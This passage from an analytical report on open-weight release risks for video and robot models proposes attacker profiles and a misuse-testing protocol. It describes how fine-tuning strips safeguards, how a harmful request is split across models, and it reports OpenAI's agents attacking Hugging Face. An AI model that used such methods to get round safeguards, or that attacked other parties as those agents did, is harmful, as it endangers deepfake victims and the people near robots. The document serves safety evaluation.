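| Training data (3 problems) | Predicting what a filter will remove, and which abilities arise from harmless data | A model can learn how projectiles move from videos of ball games |
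| Resistance to tampering (3) | Making a model forget, hold a false belief or ignore harmful material that users supply | Users can supply a photograph of the victim |
| Tests after tampering (4) | Choosing which attacks to try, and testing thousands of models | Hobbyists publish adapters by the thousand |
| Staged deployment (3) | Sharing part of a model without letting users reconstruct the rest | A robot may be unable to wait for a server |
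| Tracing models (3) | Marking weights durably, working out a model's ancestry, proving how someone trained it | Investigators could identify the model inside an undressing app |

One form of staged deployment splits the model, so that users run some layers and the developer keeps the others on a server. This is slow for models that remove noise in stages, because every stage requires another exchange of messages. If a user ran half of DreamDojo this way and each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the messages alone would take 1.75 seconds for a short clip with the slower version, which needs 35 exchanges. The faster version needs four, which would take 0.2 seconds, a delay some robots could tolerate.

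Proof of training would help with a problem that came up with both Wan and Cosmos. In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that it had applied a certain filter to its training data, without revealing the data. At present, this takes far too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters.

### Describing the attacker first

A safety test always assumes some kind of attacker, often without saying so. Zhang proposes that developers write the description down before they run the test, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description has six attributes, each with several levels. Zhang applies it only to hacking and weapons of mass destruction, but the attributes also suit world models:

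| Attribute | Teenager making a deepfake of a classmate | Armed group adapting a robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can follow a guide or use an app | Can retrain a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Almost none | Weapons and robotics |
| Organisational capacity | Acts alone | A team with divided tasks |
| Operational infrastructure | A gaming card, or somebody else's server | Robots, a workshop, rented GPUs |
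| Financial capacity | Pocket money | Enough to buy and lose machines |
| Time horizon | An evening | Months |

In such a table for gpt-oss, two entries seem not to match, because the imagined attacker is skilled and rich but OpenAI's threshold in biology concerns help for novices. The entries are consistent if experts retrain a model and pass it on to novices, and Wallace and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what a novice could get. A table for deepfakes also needs to describe both the person who modifies the model and the person who uses it, because the teenager often depends on an adapter that a more skilled stranger has made.

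The six attributes omit how close the attacker is to the victim, which matters a great deal for deepfakes. A classmate has photographs of the victim, knows who will be hurt by the video and can send it to the whole school.

The proposal, from June 2026, offers a vocabulary but no evidence that using it improves evaluations. It would at least have made Moonshot's figures easier to interpret. A drop from 90.5% to 81.0% could frustrate a beginner but make no difference to a criminal gang that can fine-tune the model.

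### The two debates side by side

| | Language models | Video models | Robot models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Help with weapons, hacking | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | Physical injury, weapons |
| Evidence so far | Criminals use them for phishing and hacking; no weapon of mass destruction traced to one in the sources here | Thousands of illegal videos confirmed, seldom traced to a particular model | None in the published accounts of DreamDojo and Praxis-1 |
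| Who suffers it | Attacked organisations; potentially a whole population | Particular people, mostly women and girls | Whoever is near the machine |
| What filtering can remove | Specialist biology, with some success; hacking, less so | Nudity or people, until somebody fine-tunes the model | Very little, because harmful and useful movements overlap |
| Existing tests | Established ones for biology and hacking, rarely run on a modified model | Red-teaming of a few models, none reported after harmful fine-tuning | Success at tasks |
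| What else a misuser needs | For a weapon, a laboratory and materials; for hacking, a target and computing power | A few photographs, or an app | Machines, training data and engineers |
| Delay of open models | Four to seven months | About half a year for Genie 3 | No good estimate |

The British institute estimated that open language models were six to ten months behind closed ones at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi puts K3 at least four months behind closed models and probably six. Open counterparts of Genie 3 took about as long to appear, so withholding weights seems to cause a similar delay in both fields. That delay is easier to use well against hacking than against the copying of people's faces. Software makers can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before an equally good open one appears, but nobody can make a face impossible for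 a video model to copy.

The arguments that release is permanent and that filters can be removed apply to every kind of model, since they depend only on who holds the file. Some other arguments from the language-model debate do not apply to world models.

Supporters of open language models argue that the models help defenders as well as attackers. For example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Moonshot makes the same argument about older software that gets little attention. Zhang doubts that defenders gain as much as attackers, who need to find only one flaw. The argument is weaker still for deepfakes. A platform can train detection software on Wan's output to help it remove a video after somebody has posted it, but the woman in the video cannot protect herself by downloading Wan.

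Another common argument is that dangerous information is already public. O'Brien and colleagues make a version of it, noting that a person could use a search tool without the language model. The argument doesn't work for a sexual video of a particular woman, which is not on the web until somebody makes it, so the fair comparison for a video generator is with other generators.

A safeguard that only adds effort can also prevent a larger share of the harm from a video model than from a language model. Suppose 1,000 casual misusers and ten skilled ones want to use a model, and a safeguard stops 90% of the casual ones and none of the skilled (all the figures here are invented). If each misuser would make one deepfake, the safeguard cuts the total from 1,010 to 110, or by 89%. Suppose instead that they all want a biological weapon, and that a casual misuser has a one-in-a-million chance of success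 and a skilled one has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The safeguard then cuts the expected number of successes from 0.011 to 0.0101, or by about 8%. Such a safeguard can therefore be worth having on a video model even if it would not justify publishing a dangerous language model. The benefit lasts only until a skilled user shares a version without the safeguard.

There is also more evidence of harm from video models than from language models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not yet occurred, but that this did not prove they were safe. People who worry about language models have to argue from a rare event that may never happen. Video models already have victims, and the dispute is over how many of them a particular release added.

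### Models that belong to both debates

Cosmos 3 contains a language-model reasoner that users can run without the video generator. A developer would have to test both parts, because the biology and hacking tests used for language models don't cover video generation. PAN 2 depends on a separate language model to plan events, and Tang and colleagues turned the language model Qwen into a robot controller.

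Casper and colleagues include FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, among the image generators that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes. The company has since added robot actions to FLUX 3, so the same family of models now raises questions about physical harm as well as imagery.

When combined, two models could also do something that neither could do alone, even if each passed its own test. For example, a language model might supply a chemical recipe, and a robot model without any chemistry knowledge might carry out its steps, such as "pour the blue bottle into the beaker". Wallace and colleagues mention a similar trick with text, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless parts.

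### What a test for a world model would measure

No developer has published a full misuse test for a world model along the lines of the gpt-oss study, but the work on language models and deepfakes suggests what one would involve:

1. Describe the attackers in advance, including at least a casual user, a hobbyist who makes adapters and, for robot models, a funded group with machines.
2. Test the weights with every external guardrail switched off.
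3. Fine-tune the model towards the harm, and try other changes that users make, such as merging it with existing adapters.
4. Do the same to the best models already public, and compare the results with a fixed baseline as well.
5. Test the model together with a language model and a search tool.

For child abuse material, the third step needs a harmless substitute, such as the pictures of children wearing glasses that Creţu and colleagues used. Robot models need substitutes too. A team could measure how reliably a robot places a weight beside a moving dummy, and how many demonstrations it needs to learn this. Ordinary benchmarks such as RoboLab measure success at household tasks, but not how much retraining it would take to repurpose the robot.

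The most useful result would be a cost, not a score. For a given attacker and a given level of harm, the developer could report

saving = cost with the best existing model − cost with the new model

where cost includes pictures or demonstrations, computing time and skilled labour. Suppose an existing video model needs 200 pictures and 40 GPU-hours to produce a convincing deepfake, and a new one needs ten pictures and one GPU-hour (invented figures). If the finished videos look equally good, a quality benchmark shows no marginal risk, yet many more people could manage the second procedure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison leaves out ease of fine-tuning.

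Such a test could reveal a danger but could not prove a model safe, because an attacker may find a method that the developer did not try. Zhang stresses this limit for language models. The developer would also have to decide before the test which result would stop the release. Cost is a weaker reason to skip the test than the gpt-oss study might suggest. In that study, OpenAI was imitating an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, whereas a hobbyist can make a deepfake adapter on one good graphics card.
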